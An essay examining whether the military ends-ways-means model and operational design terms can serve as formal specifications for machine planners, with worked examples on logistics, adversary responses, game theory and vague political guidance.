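# Ends, Ways and Means as a Specification for Machine Planners

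## The vocabulary of strategy and what a machine planner needs

Ends, ways and means is a model of strategy that the armed forces of the United States and its NATO allies use to turn political aims into military plans. The ends are objectives, the ways are courses of action that might reach them, and the means are the resources those courses of action use up. Operational design is a larger method that staff planners, who write the plans, have built around this model to frame a problem and outline a campaign. Its terms include the end state, the line of effort and the center of gravity.

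Computer scientists developed a separate vocabulary for machine planners, software that produces or ranks plans. A machine planner needs a specification, a statement of the desired result precise enough for a program to test whether a plan achieves it. Both vocabularies have words for goals, actions and resources, so the military one may seem to be a specification already, or close to one. Political leaders give the military written or spoken direction, called guidance. Whether the military vocabulary is a specification depends on how that guidance changes when it is translated into formal terms.

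### Lykke's stool

One teacher, Arthur F. Lykke Jr., largely created the ends, ways and means model in its present form. It is much younger than the works of Sun Tzu and Clausewitz, which writers of doctrine, the official teaching on how forces operate, like to quote alongside it. In *Rethinking Strategy*, Webb (2019) traced the model's history through the archives of the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and an interview with Lykke.

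Lykke, an artillery colonel who had commanded a battalion in Vietnam, joined the college's faculty in 1976. The head of the strategy department told him to rethink how the college taught strategy. He sat in on classes and read Clausewitz, Thucydides and the political science journals, but had no idea how to condense the reading into a six-week course. More than forty years later, Lykke told Webb that the answer had come to him in a dream as a three-legged stool, which he hurriedly sketched in the middle of the night.

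In Lykke's stool, the seat is military strategy and the legs are ends, ways and means. The seat is level when the legs match and tilts when one is too short, for example when the available forces cannot carry out the concept. The tilt represents risk. To level the seat, a strategist can find more forces, settle for a smaller objective, or think of a way to reach the same objective with fewer resources.

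On 13 January 1987, Lykke presented the ends, ways and means model to the Senate Armed Services Committee during hearings on the Reagan administration's military strategy. His slides gave each term a military meaning. An end was a military objective, "a specific mission or task to which military efforts and resources are applied", such as deterring war or defending US territory. A way was a "military strategic concept", such as forward defense, which Lykke equated with the course of action a commander chooses after studying the situation. The means were forces of every kind, along with manpower, materiel and money. Lykke also told the senators that the military must translate political guidance into "feasible, doable military objectives". The model starts after that translation, since its ends are already military objectives.

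The three other panelists, from the Navy, the Air Force and the National Defense University, did not adopt Lykke's terms, and each criticized the model. Two years later, *Military Review*, an Army journal that had rejected the article in 1981, nevertheless ran it as the cover story of its May 1989 issue under the title "Defining Military Strategy". The article reduced the model to an equation, strategy = ends + ways + means. Lykke credited the three words to General Maxwell Taylor, who had supposedly used them in a speech at the War College in 1981. Webb searched the college's visitor files for that year and found no record of Taylor.

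By then a generation of colonels had learned the model in class. Lykke edited the college's strategy reader through five editions in the 1980s, included the article in it, and stayed on as a civilian professor after leaving the Army in 1984. Webb, who thinks the model is unsound, attributes its success to Lykke's position at the college and the circumstances of the decade. The model also passed into doctrine, where three documents use it without citing Lykke. The Army's 2010 planning manual describes every plan as a balance of ends, ways and means against risk. The 2017 edition of Joint Publication 5-0, the joint planning manual for the US services, puts ways, means and ends in brackets in its definition of joint planning. A companion note on strategy from 2018 goes further, stating that "all strategies entail the same fundamental logic of ends, ways, and means."

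The ends-ways-means model remains in use. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which took effect in June, a plan sets out how actions and effects (ways) and resources (means) will achieve the objectives (ends). Iain King, a former British official writing for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, complains that officers of every rank now accept an ends-ways-means analysis as a full answer to the question of what their strategy is. He grants that the model suits some problems, such as a humanitarian crisis in which the end is shelter for everyone, the way is to have the army hand out tents, and the means are whatever the army needs for the job.

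### What operational design adds

Lykke's model gives a staff planner three headings but little help in filling them. That hardly matters in a simple case like the tents, but in a crisis where nobody has yet agreed what the problem is, staff planners need a procedure for turning a paragraph of guidance into a list of tasks, and operational design provides it.

The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026) shows how the US Air Force teaches operational design to mid-career officers. The students work on a fictional crisis in the South China Sea. They first compare the current situation with the desired one and write a statement of the problem that separates the two. Next they identify design elements, such as centers of gravity, lines of effort and decisive points, and combine them into a single outline called the operational approach. They split into teams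 only after this step, and each team develops distinct courses of action that must all carry out the same approach.

According to the syllabus, the current edition of Joint Publication 5-0 is dated 1 July 2025. Older editions still circulate, partly because the military keeps some current manuals off the open web. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), a chart of the whole series, marks the ones that require a military identity card to open. The latest issue of the Pentagon's official dictionary of military terms is from December 2025, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*. The main terms have kept roughly the same senses for years. An invented case helps to tell them apart. Suppose a hostile state has mined a strait and placed missile batteries along its shore, and political leaders direct a joint force to restore shipping.

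The end state is the set of conditions that should hold once the operation has succeeded. Here, those conditions might be that merchant ships pass without escort, the batteries no longer threaten the channel, and insurers cover the route at ordinary rates. An objective is a single clear and attainable goal that the force directs its efforts toward, such as a mine-free channel. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, planning at this level turns national guidance into activities that achieve objectives and attain the military end state.

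A line of effort is a series of tasks and objectives that share a purpose, wherever they take place. "Restore commercial confidence" could be one, and it might include both patrols in the strait and meetings with insurers in London. Staff planners call the series a line of operation when its tasks are linked by geography, as when a force clears one stretch of channel after another.

The center of gravity is the source of power from which a side draws its strength, freedom of action or will to fight. The term comes from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who explained it through examples but never defined it technically. Officers have argued over the definition for decades, and one staff planner might name the missile batteries while another names the leadership that ordered the mining. Mitchell (2026), in *Can Clausewitz's "Center of Gravity" Survive the Digital Age?*, counts the United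 States, Britain, Australia, France, Israel and NATO among those whose doctrine uses the concept, and notes that the 2020 edition of the US manual listed twelve characteristics of it, some of them vague.

Commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the desired end state. Commanders write it so that subordinates can adapt when the plan no longer fits the situation. For example, if the minesweepers arrive late, a captain can improvise only if they know the purpose behind the sweeping schedule, which is to get grain through before winter.

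A course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission. The force could strike the batteries first and sweep the mines afterward, or sweep at night under air cover and leave the batteries alone. The Air Command and Staff College has its students check each course of action against five tests. A suitable course of action would accomplish the mission. A feasible one fits the time and resources available, and an acceptable one is worth the likely losses and the risk. It must also differ enough from the others to give the commander a real choice, and it must be complete, covering who does what, when, where and how.

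### What a machine planner takes in

Programmers must give a machine planner four things. The first is a way of describing states. A state is a snapshot of the situation that gives a value to every variable the planner can reason about. The second is a set of actions, each with its preconditions (what must be true before the action can start) and its effects (what it changes). The third is the limits on resources. The fourth is either a goal condition, which is a statement about the world that a plan must make true, or an objective function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number so that the program can rank them.

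In symbols, let *s*₀ be the starting state and let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, and each action produces the next state:

*s*ₖ = *f*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ)

The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken, no resource drops below zero, and the last state *s*ₙ satisfies the goal condition *G*. With an objective function *U*, the planner searches the plans that respect the preconditions and resource limits for the one with the highest *U*(*s*ₙ).

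The force that is to reopen the strait is a small example. Its ships sail in 24 hours and need 300 tons of supplies from an inland depot. One truck convoy and one train can carry the supplies to the port, but for simplicity only one moves at a time.

```
Start:        300 tons at depot, 0 at port; trucks and train at depot;
              60 units of fuel; hour 0
Trucks out:   trucks must be at depot; moves up to 100 tons; 4 hours, 10 fuel
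Trucks back:  trucks must be at port; 4 hours, 10 fuel
Train out:    train must be at depot; moves up to 200 tons; 12 hours, 50 fuel
Goal:         300 tons at port, hour no later than 24
```

There are two ways to move the 300 tons without unnecessary trips. The trucks can make three loaded runs with two returns between them, which takes 20 hours and 50 units of fuel. Or the train can take 200 tons and the trucks the other 100, which takes 16 hours and all 60 units. Both plans satisfy the goal condition, so a planner given only that condition has no basis for choosing between them.

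An objective function lets the planner choose between the two plans, but someone has to write it. If the planner minimizes hours, it chooses the train, and if it minimizes fuel, it chooses the trucks. If it minimizes hours + *w* × fuel, the truck plan scores 20 + 50*w* and the train plan 16 + 60*w*, so it chooses the trucks once *w* exceeds 0.4. *w* is a judgment about what an hour is worth in fuel, and it can't be computed from the description of the depot.

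Tightening the limits creates something like the imbalance in Lykke's stool. With 55 units of fuel, only the truck plan works, and with a deadline of 18 hours, only the train plan does. With both limits, the planner reports that no plan exists. Lykke's stool would tilt a little here, representing a risk that a commander might accept. The planner can't represent that risk because its goal condition is either true or false, so the programmers would have to add probabilities. If the train breaks down on one trip in ten, making its fuel and cargo unavailable, the train plan reaches the goal with probability 0.9, and somebody must decide whether that is good enough.

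Some of the five tests for a course of action carry over easily to machine planning. Suitability resembles the check that the final state satisfies the goal, and feasibility the check on preconditions and fuel. Acceptability requires an objective function, or at least a limit on plan cost. The other terms of operational design also have counterparts, though some match only loosely.

| Military term | Nearest technical counterpart | In the port problem |
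|---|---|---|
| Objective (end) | Goal condition; an objective function where success comes in degrees | 300 tons at the port by hour 24 |
| End state | All the goal conditions together, true at the same time | The same single condition, since the problem has only one |
| Course of action (way) | A candidate plan: a sequence of actions | Five truck journeys, or the train and one truck run |
| Means | Resource limits, and the actions that the available equipment allows | 60 units of fuel, one convoy, one train |
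| Risk | The probability that the plan misses its goal, or the expected loss | Absent until someone adds the chance of a breakdown |
| Line of effort | A set of linked subgoals, with the actions that serve them | Absent; the problem is too small to need one |
| Center of gravity | No standard counterpart; perhaps the element whose loss would leave the opponent without a workable plan | Absent; there is no opponent |
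| Commander's intent | A higher goal from which the planner could work out a new goal condition | Absent; the ships appear nowhere in the specification |

An example tests the last row of the table. If the ships moved to a harbor farther up the coast at hour 6, a convoy commander who knew what the supplies were for would turn the trucks around. The machine planner, with its goal condition unchanged, would still send 300 tons to an empty port, and the plan would pass every check. The programmers could fix this by including the ships in the goal, but only if they had thought of the ships and the guidance had mentioned them. For every row, the question is whether the technical counterpart keeps the meaning of the military term and, if not, what is lost.

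## Ends, ways and means written as an optimization problem

Lykke's equation, strategy = ends + ways + means, doesn't work as arithmetic. Webb points out that removing a term from a sum still leaves a total. By the equation, a force with an objective and a concept but no ships would still have a strategy, only a smaller one. The terms also lack a common unit. M.L. Cavanaugh, an Army major who criticized the model in a 2017 essay for the Modern War Institute, remarked that war's units of measure are as different as bombs and bandages.

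The stool is a better starting point. Its legs have to match, so the available means must cover the cost of the way, and the way must lead to the ends. A program can check both requirements if they take this form:

find *x* in *X* such that *c*(*x*) ≤ *M* and *o*(*x*) ∈ *E*

Here *X* is the set of ways under consideration, *c*(*x*) is the cost of way *x*, and *M* is the stock of means. The outcome that staff planners predict from *x* is *o*(*x*), and *E* is the set of outcomes that count as achieving the ends. Cost is a list (ships, fuel, days, money), and the inequality must hold for every item on it, so nobody has to add bombs to bandages. If success comes in degrees, an objective function *U* replaces the second condition:

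maximize *U*(*o*(*x*)) over *x* in *X*, subject to *c*(*x*) ≤ *M*

Lykke's stool tilts when no way meets both conditions. His remedies change the problem by enlarging *M*, widening *E* to include more modest outcomes, or adding a new way to *X*. Each change can only add solutions, but the model has no rule for choosing among them.

Webb also objects that a strategist can balance ends, ways and means perfectly and still miss the objective. In the formal version, this can happen because a force can check *c*(*x*) ≤ *M* from its own records, but *o*(*x*) is a prediction about the world.

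| Input | Place in Lykke's model | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| *E*, the outcomes that count as success | Ends | Political guidance |
| *X*, the candidate ways | Ways | Staff planners |
| *M*, the available resources | Means | Force and budget records |
| *c*, the cost of each way | Implied by the balance | Logistics tables |
| *o*, the outcome of each way | None | A theory of cause and effect |
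| The opponent's response | None, except as part of risk | Intelligence on its options and aims |
| A rule for revising *E* | None, though Lykke allowed smaller objectives | Political leaders, once they know the costs |

Even the inputs that Lykke named are less precise than their symbols make them look. His 1989 article described ways as courses of action, as methods of applying force and as "military strategic concepts", and Webb found no explanation of how these differ or how to combine them. A staff planner can satisfy the model by entering a label such as "Shock and Awe" under ways, but a program can't calculate a cost or an outcome from that label.

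### Why a way should produce an end

In the port problem, the outcome function was trivial, since a convoy that left with 100 tons arrived with 100 tons. In the mined strait problem, *o* has to relate an air strike on missile batteries to the rates insurers charge, and no logistics table contains that relationship.

In *Ends+Ways+Means=(Bad) Strategy*, published in the Army War College's own quarterly in winter 2016–17, Meiser charged that the formula had become a crutch. In his view, it leads officers to treat strategy as matching resources to goals and to neglect the ways. In other words, they work hard on *c*(*x*) ≤ *M* and take *o*(*x*) for granted. In the Modern War Institute's *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan*, a strategy teacher describes how, after concentrating for years on gaps between ends and means, they came to think that a clear diagnosis and a believable account of success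 matter more.

Meiser would define a strategy as a theory of success, a causal explanation of how certain actions will bring about a certain result. In *The Strategy Delusion*, Meiser and Nath applied this definition to the 2017 National Security Strategy of the United States. They found no explicit theory in it, so they reconstructed an implicit one, that military superiority causes national security. In the notation above, this theory is an outcome function that depends on *M* and hardly at all on *x*. They found it weak in both internal validity (whether the actions and goals are clear and the reasoning connects them) and external validity (whether existing knowledge suggests that it would work). The United States already had the world's strongest military, and if it was losing the global competition anyway, they saw little reason to expect slightly more superiority to help. Some theorists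 of international relations also expect a dominant power to frighten other states into combining against it.

The best allocation also depends on the shape of the function. King notes in the Modern War Institute's *Beyond Ends, Ways, and Means* that budget planners usually assume diminishing returns, with each extra dollar buying slightly less than the one before. In war, one more unit can turn a defeat into a narrow victory. Suppose a force has four battalions and two bridges to hold, and each bridge falls unless at least three battalions defend it. A planner that assumes diminishing returns would favor an even split and lose both bridges, but sending three battalions to one bridge would save it.

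Lykke represents risk as the tilt of a stool whose legs (ends, ways and means) are mismatched. Meiser (2024), in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, argues that risk almost always comes from misjudging what an action will cause. His example is the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, where he says the Biden administration assumed that a rapid exit would minimize American casualties without immediately destabilizing the country. In this account the error was that prediction, not a shortage of troops or aircraft.

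Meiser's remedy is to write theories of failure alongside the theory of success, such as "a rapid exit causes the Afghan forces to collapse". A program could store these as rival outcome functions, each with a probability. Meiser also wants strategists to draw their theories as arrow diagrams, because prose lets a writer hint at causation without committing to it. Software can process such diagrams, but a machine planner would also need the strength of the effect each arrow represents. Meiser thinks the strategist's main difficulty in analyzing risk is estimating the size of an effect in advance.

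### An opponent who also chooses

The function *o*(*x*) depends only on one side's choice. Milevski (2023), in *Western strategy's two logics*, argues that war always has both an instrumental logic, because force serves a purpose, and an adversarial logic, because somebody is resisting. Ends, ways and means covers only the instrumental logic. Lykke included risk, but he never tied it specifically to the enemy's actions. Milevski quotes the strategist Antulio Echevarria, who holds that a plan is enough only when there is no adversary, so by his test the optimization problem above produces a plan rather than a strategy.

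The omission is most serious when the end is someone else's behavior. Milevski had argued earlier, in Military Strategy Magazine's *Whence Derives Predictability in Strategy*, that no choice of means and ways leads directly to deterrence or regional stability, because both depend on how the enemy responds. Yet "deter war" was one of the sample objectives Lykke showed the Senate.

To include the opponent, the outcome function needs a second argument, *o*(*x*, *r*), where *r* is the response. Suppose the force at the strait can afford two ways of reopening it, and the opponent can adapt by hiding its missile launchers. With invented figures, the probabilities of success are:

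| Way | Opponent does not adapt | Opponent adapts |
|---|---|---|
| A: strike the batteries, then sweep the mines | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B: sweep at night under air cover | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A planner using the static model has only the first column, so it picks A. A planner using a worst-case calculation compares the lowest figure in each row, 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, and picks B.

Between these extremes, let *q* be the probability that the opponent adapts. A then succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.5*q* and B with probability 0.6 − 0.1*q*. Both probabilities are 0.55 at *q* = 0.5, so A is better below that point and B above it. Elkus (2014), in *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End*, recommends simulations for this kind of analysis, which varies one parameter to look for the critical value at which behavior changes.

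Assigning a probability to the opponent's response still treats it as a chance event, when the opponent actually chooses it and weighs the drawbacks. Suppose hidden launchers are slower to fire, and the opponent considers that as bad as a 0.2 rise in the force's chance of success. Hiding them cuts that chance by 0.5 against A but only 0.1 against B, so the opponent would hide them only against A. If the opponent sees the force's choice before responding, A succeeds with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6, which makes B a better choice than it appeared from the worst-case figure. If the opponent considered slower firing worse than a 0.5 rise in the force's chance of success, it would never hide the launchers, and A would be the better choice.

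The best choice also depends on timing. Suppose the price is 0.2 again, but each side must commit without knowing the other's choice. An opponent expecting A would adapt, a force expecting adaptation would switch to B, and an opponent expecting B would stop adapting, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. The standard solution in game theory is for both sides to randomize, with the force choosing A one time in four and the opponent adapting half the time. A specification should therefore state the opponent's options, its aims, and what it will know when it chooses.

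Elkus also argues that a strategist can balance ends, ways and means disastrously and still win if the enemy balances them worse. One side's balance therefore can't measure the quality of its strategy.

Milevski would not accept the table as a complete fix. He argues that game theory covers both logics but reduces strategy to decisions and leaves out performance. Unlike a poker player folding a hand, a force can carry out a sound decision badly. In his example, King Pyrrhus defeated the Romans in 280 BC and again the next year, and reportedly lamented that one more such victory would undo him. A table of success probabilities would count those victories the same as victories with few losses. Programmers could carry the surviving forces forward from each battle to the next, but they would then need estimates for every stage of the campaign.

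### Ends that change once the price is known

The formal problem also takes *E* as fixed. At the 1987 Senate hearing, the other panelists argued that objectives change in war, so political leaders can't realistically settle them all beforehand. A commenter on Cavanaugh's essay proposed that the ends are a function of domestic factors and of what enemies, allies and neutrals do. That is plausible, but nobody knows what the function is.

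Lykke's model doesn't cover the case where the resources are sufficient but the objective isn't worth them. Suppose the force at the strait has twenty ships. It would lose six of them opening the strait to unescorted merchant traffic, or one running escorted convoys. If *E* contains only unescorted passage, the six-ship plan meets both conditions and the planner returns it. *M* records what the force has, not what its leaders are willing to lose, so the program doesn't report that they could keep most of the trade while losing only one ship.

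Programmers could set a maximum on the resources used for each end. Alternatively, the program could list several versions of the end, with the way to reach each that uses the fewest resources, and let political leaders choose after seeing what each requires. With the list, nobody has to state in advance how many ships a shipping lane is worth.

King would replace the single calculation with problem-driven iterative adaptation, a cycle that development agencies use. Its users try several responses to a problem, use the results in the next round and expand what works. He sees the same process in the combined-arms tactics that the Allies had developed by 1918, after four years and millions of deaths. By his own account, the process dealt with an adapting enemy but not with the need to rethink ends. The Allies improved their ways and their predictions but kept the enemy's military defeat as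 their end, and it did not secure the peace.

### Whether to drop the model

A senior officer once told Cavanaugh that a draft strategy needed a clearer ends, ways and means analysis, and Cavanaugh, who was outranked, added one. In the essay, Cavanaugh objects that the model is too formulaic, that its ends are never really final, that it minimizes the adversary, and that American strategy has been unremarkable since the military adopted it. The last objection is the weakest, as Cavanaugh partly concedes by noting that correlation is not causation. Domestic politics, relations between civilian and military leaders, and many other factors could also explain the record.

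Cavanaugh would keep the model only to check whether a plan is feasible, as when a staff planner works out that getting a tank to Timbuktu takes 500 gallons of fuel. For a specification, that means keeping the constraint *c*(*x*) ≤ *M*, which software handles well, and finding the rest of the specification elsewhere. Cavanaugh's replacement is a theory of success expressed in words, which a machine planner can't test until somebody turns it into an outcome function.

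Jacqueline Whitt, then a professor at the War College, replied within weeks in an essay that the college's online journal, War Room (2024), later re-released. Whitt grants that the model omits the adversary, the environment and adaptation, but argues that it is still worth having, citing the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Strategists who fail to separate ends, ways and means may mistake means for ends, or list desirable outcomes next to available resources without connecting them. Whitt finds the second fault in recent National Security Strategies. Meiser and Nath found much the same fault in the 2017 edition, but blamed planning that starts from resources, the habit Meiser attributes to the formula.

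By then the War College was teaching strategy as the "alignment" of ends, ways and means, informed by risk. Milevski complains that nobody explained how aligning differs from balancing, and the formal statement is the same for both. The college also taught a test for strategies that includes acceptability, which supplies the missing limit on what may be given up to reach the ends. The test covers risk too, but still has no separate criterion for the opponent.

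Whitt's defense works for people because they can switch models. Whitt suggests imagining the stool on a muddy field, or comparing strategy to a marathon in which the runners attack one another. Milevski similarly observes that Lykke expected users to fill the gaps from experience. A machine planner has only the inputs that programmers give it, and a wider search can make an omission worse. Among a thousand candidate ways, the one with the highest static score may well rank first because the model ignores an enemy response, as happens with A in the example. Whitt's point about keeping the terms separate does apply to software, which could reject "deploy two carriers" as an entry under ends.

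Elkus argues that Lykke meant ends, ways and means as questions for students to ask, and that the defense community turned them into variables to fill in. This reading suits a specification better. Lykke later said in Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt (2020) that he had never meant the model to be "the be all and the end all", which supports Elkus's reading.

Elkus also separates problems that suit optimization from those that don't. Moving a force efficiently across an ocean is a calculation about time and space, and a program can optimize it. When allies disagree about what the problem is, the work is mostly negotiation. Some problems are so complex that past experience is a poor guide. For these, he recommends "good enough" solutions and constant reflection on how the strategist has framed the problem.

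On this reading, the model is a list of questions whose answers are the inputs to the optimization. Lykke asks what to achieve, how and with what. He leaves out why each way should work, what the opponent wants and could do, and how much the leaders would sacrifice before settling for less. A program can be set to run only when every question has an answer, but it can't check whether the answers are right. Staff planners and intelligence analysts can attempt most of the questions, but only political leaders can decide what counts as success and how much to sacrifice for it.

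## Why political leaders write vague guidance

Political leaders often give the military guidance without specifying what counts as success or how much they would sacrifice for it. In 2015 the Director of the Joint Staff, the headquarters that supports the top US military officer, described the disagreement between the military and political leaders to a group of defense fellows: "We want objectives, they want options" (*Toward a Concept of Good Civilian Guidance*, RealClearWorld, 2020).

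Some vague guidance is careless, and staff planners can fix it by asking a question. But leaders also have reasons to be vague on purpose, and the right way to formalize a vague sentence depends on why it is vague.

### What leaders gain from vagueness

Vague wording can hold together a coalition whose members want different things. In 1984, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity is a poor standard for judging how well people in organizations communicate, because they have several goals that often conflict. Ambiguity lets them act together anyway, which Eisenberg called "unified diversity". The UN Security Council used ambiguous wording in November 1967, after Israel had captured territory from three Arab neighbors. Resolution 242, which passed unanimously, called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel could read this as some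 of the territories, and Arab governments could read it as all of them. If the text had said "some" or "all", the Council would have had to settle that dispute before passing the resolution.

The people who draft vague guidance may not know how much its readings differ. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) note that people who work together often bring different aims and leave them unstated. Some researchers therefore consider ambiguity an obstacle to joint action, while others, following Eisenberg, consider it a resource.

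Leaders may also want to hide their limits from an opponent. Taipei, Beijing and Washington all avoid clarity about Taiwan and keep one another guessing, according to *Strategic Communications, Ambiguity, and Taiwan*. If Washington announced what would make it fight, Beijing could plan to stop just short of that point. Leaders could be vague in public and give the military precise guidance in secret, but secrets leak. Rapp (2016), in *Ensuring Effective Military Voice*, recalls that Donald Rumsfeld's Pentagon accused the Joint Chiefs in 2002 of leaking their unhappiness with the Iraq war plan. In 2009, the Obama White House rebuked General Stanley McChrystal over leaks about his assessment of the war in Afghanistan. Leaders who expect leaks have a reason to keep their secret guidance vague too.

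Vague aims also keep options open while the facts are unknown. *They are always ambiguous* (2023), a study of how organizations communicate, notes that ambiguous statements make it easier to deny things and change course. The 2026 war with Iran shows how quickly aims can change. When President Trump launched it in late February, he forecast that it would last four to five weeks, according to AP's *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (2026). Iran then exploited the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20% of the world's oil and has been largely closed since the war began. By late August, reopening the strait was one of the main American goals, but it was not among the original objectives, so a specification written from the February aims would have omitted it.

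Specific aims also make it easier to assign blame. Six months into the war, AP reviewed Trump's objectives one by one and reported tactical success in degrading Iran's military, but found that other key objectives remained unfulfilled or had shifted. Vaguer aims would have been harder to check. Political parties have the same incentive, according to *Campaign Promises, Political Ambiguity, and Globalization*. Voters expect ambitious promises and punish governing parties that break them, but governments highly exposed to the world economy have less power to deliver. Parties therefore make promises compatible with many results. This motive is the hardest to reconcile with a machine planner, because a leader who fears blame would rather not write a specification that a plan can fail to meet.

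### Ends that leaders discover by looking at options

Sometimes leaders are vague because they don't yet know what they want. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an administrator in charge of policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the administrator would list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings. They would then work out how much of each value to trade for the others, and compare all possible policies, from strict central control to a completely free market. The administrator could instead try to keep prices level, with one or two other goals in mind, and ignore most other values for the moment.

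The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* summarizes Lindblom's contrast between the two methods. In the textbook method, people choose their goals first and then look for the means. In the second, they choose goals and means together, because they find out what they value by comparing actual policies. They also judge a policy by whether they can agree on it, which they can do without sharing an objective. Lykke's model starts from the ends, so it doesn't allow for that kind of agreement.

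A later assessment, *Incrementalism*, found that the evidence for Lindblom's criticism of the textbook method has grown stronger since 1959. People have limited powers of analysis, and conflicting preferences shape policy. Lindblom's alternative has done less well as a complete method, but its rules of thumb are now common in many applied fields, often combined with optimization. That combination would suit a machine planner, which could optimize within a problem that people have already narrowed.

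Presidents face much the same difficulty when they consider using force. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) explains that they can't choose an end state until they understand the costs, risks and benefits of each option. Yet under US doctrine, staff planners expect an end state before they begin the detailed work that would reveal those costs. General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, observed that elected officials ask for options first and work backward to objectives, while the military does the opposite.

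Bosnia shows how much the size of a commitment matters to leaders. Estimates from 1992 put the force needed to intervene there at 400,000 troops, a figure that Davidson and colleagues say "paralyzed" the Clinton administration. Whatever the administration wanted for Bosnia, it was not ready to commit that many troops. *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy*, a 2017 essay in The Strategy Bridge, lists what leaders usually need to know before deciding whether to use force and to what end: the size of the commitment, the costs and risks, the chance of success, and the effect on other crises. On this account, the end is partly a result of planning, but a machine planner needs it as an input.

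### The military's complaint and the reply

Many officers regard vague aims as a failure of civilian leadership. In 1984, with Vietnam in mind, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set six conditions for using force, including clearly defined political and military objectives. Colin Powell, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs in the early 1990s, updated these conditions and worked them into joint doctrine. The practical argument for clear objectives is strong. A full war plan includes a schedule for moving troops and supplies, and planners can't calculate how many troops to move until they know what the troops are supposed to achieve.

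Vague aims can also do harm after the fighting starts. Rapp, who commanded the Army War College, warns of a "retreat to the tactical", in which leaders who lack a clear strategic objective concentrate on the fighting itself. The Marines in Beirut in 1982 and 1983 were meant to serve as a neutral lever for diplomacy, but over several months they became combatants.

The guidance for the 1991 Gulf War, which many officers consider a model of clear direction, also had a gap. President George H. W. Bush had signed a written directive on the war's aims that January, but General Norman Schwarzkopf went into the cease-fire talks without clear guidance from the White House or diplomatic instructions from the State Department, according to Davidson and colleagues. He agreed to let the Iraqi army keep flying helicopters, which inadvertently enabled the killing of thousands of Shia and Kurdish rebels.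 What Iraq could do to its own population was a political question, but a general settled it because he was the one negotiating. A machine planner with a gap in its specification would also settle questions by default, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Political leaders sometimes give vague guidance because precise aims are unavailable. Rapp, a general, writes that officers learn to expect clear ends from civilians, but that strategic ends usually emerge from a long dialogue and change over time. If so, the leaders don't have a clear answer to give yet. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts examines ten critiques of the idea that strategy is practicable and concludes that the prospects for successfully implementing any particular strategy are weak at best. A precise aim is less valuable if the plan built on it is unlikely to work as intended.

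Insisting on precision can also be harmful. In the late 1990s, as the Clinton administration debated how to counter al-Qaeda, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide options", according to James Steinberg, then the deputy national security advisor. Davidson and colleagues connect this to the military's reluctance to offer options without a clearly achievable end state. The administration largely handed counterterrorism to the CIA, and the military lost much of its say in it without getting a clearer aim.

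Whether vagueness helps or harms may depend on which part of the guidance is vague. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) examined a cooperative's documents and found that vague job descriptions had made key positions dysfunctional and helped cause a crisis. But the cooperative's vague bylaws let members reinterpret its goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent. One cooperative is little evidence about armies, but the distinction fits the cease-fire. An exact rule about Iraqi aircraft could have helped Schwarzkopf even if Washington had no settled view of the postwar Gulf.

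Davidson (2013), in *Civil‐Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making*, called the frustration between presidents and their military advisors perennial and mutual. The 2016 paper's remedy is a continuing exchange in which leaders give provisional guidance, see rough options and revise the guidance. Slow planning makes this difficult. Senior civilians may wait weeks for a single workable course of action, and staff planners hardly consider alternative end states at all. Software would help if it could estimate, in an afternoon, the resources that each of several end states would require.

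### Vagueness in formal terms

A ranking of outcomes is complete if, for any two outcomes, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. Every objective function produces a complete ranking, because it assigns each outcome a number and any two numbers can be compared. An incomplete ranking leaves some pairs of outcomes uncompared.

Suppose two governments form a coalition to deal with the mined strait. One is an importer that depends on the oil, and the other is a neighbor that fears a wider war. There are three possible outcomes:

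- Open: the force destroys the missile batteries, and ships pass without escort.
- Escorted: ships pass in convoys, the batteries stay, and the war does not spread.
- Closed: no ships pass.

With ≻ meaning "is better than", their rankings are:

importer: open ≻ escorted ≻ closed

neighbor: escorted ≻ open ≻ closed

The leaders jointly direct the force to "restore shipping through the strait". This sentence expresses everything they agree on, which is that an open strait and escorted passage are each better than a closed strait. It doesn't rank an open strait against escorted passage.

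A programmer now has to write an objective function *U*. Setting *U*(closed) = 0 and *U*(escorted) = 1 is harmless, since both governments prefer escorted to closed. *U*(open) must be above 0, but it could be less than, equal to, or greater than 1.

| *U*(open) | Resulting ranking | Effect on the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | open ≻ escorted ≻ closed | The importer wins |
| Between 0 and 1 | escorted ≻ open ≻ closed | The neighbor wins |
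| Exactly 1 | open and escorted tied, both ≻ closed | The planner may choose either |

Whatever number the programmer picks, the programmer therefore settles the question that the governments left open. The tie is not neutral either, because it would let a trivial difference decide a choice that both governments take more seriously than that. If the planner also favors plans that use fewer resources, saving one ton of fuel could lead it to start a wider war or to leave the batteries in place.

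Adding up the governments' scores doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose each government scores the outcomes from 0 to 10. The importer gives 10 to open and 6 to escorted, while the neighbor gives 4 to open and 10 to escorted. Escorted wins 16 to 14. If the importer lowers its score for escorted to 2, open wins 14 to 12, although neither government has changed its order of preference. Analysts have methods for eliciting such scores, but the governments would first have to agree to decide by the sum.

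A planner can still use the incomplete ranking. It can discard any plan that leaves the strait closed if another plan would get ships through at an acceptable cost. It can then return the best plan for each of the other two outcomes and let the governments choose.

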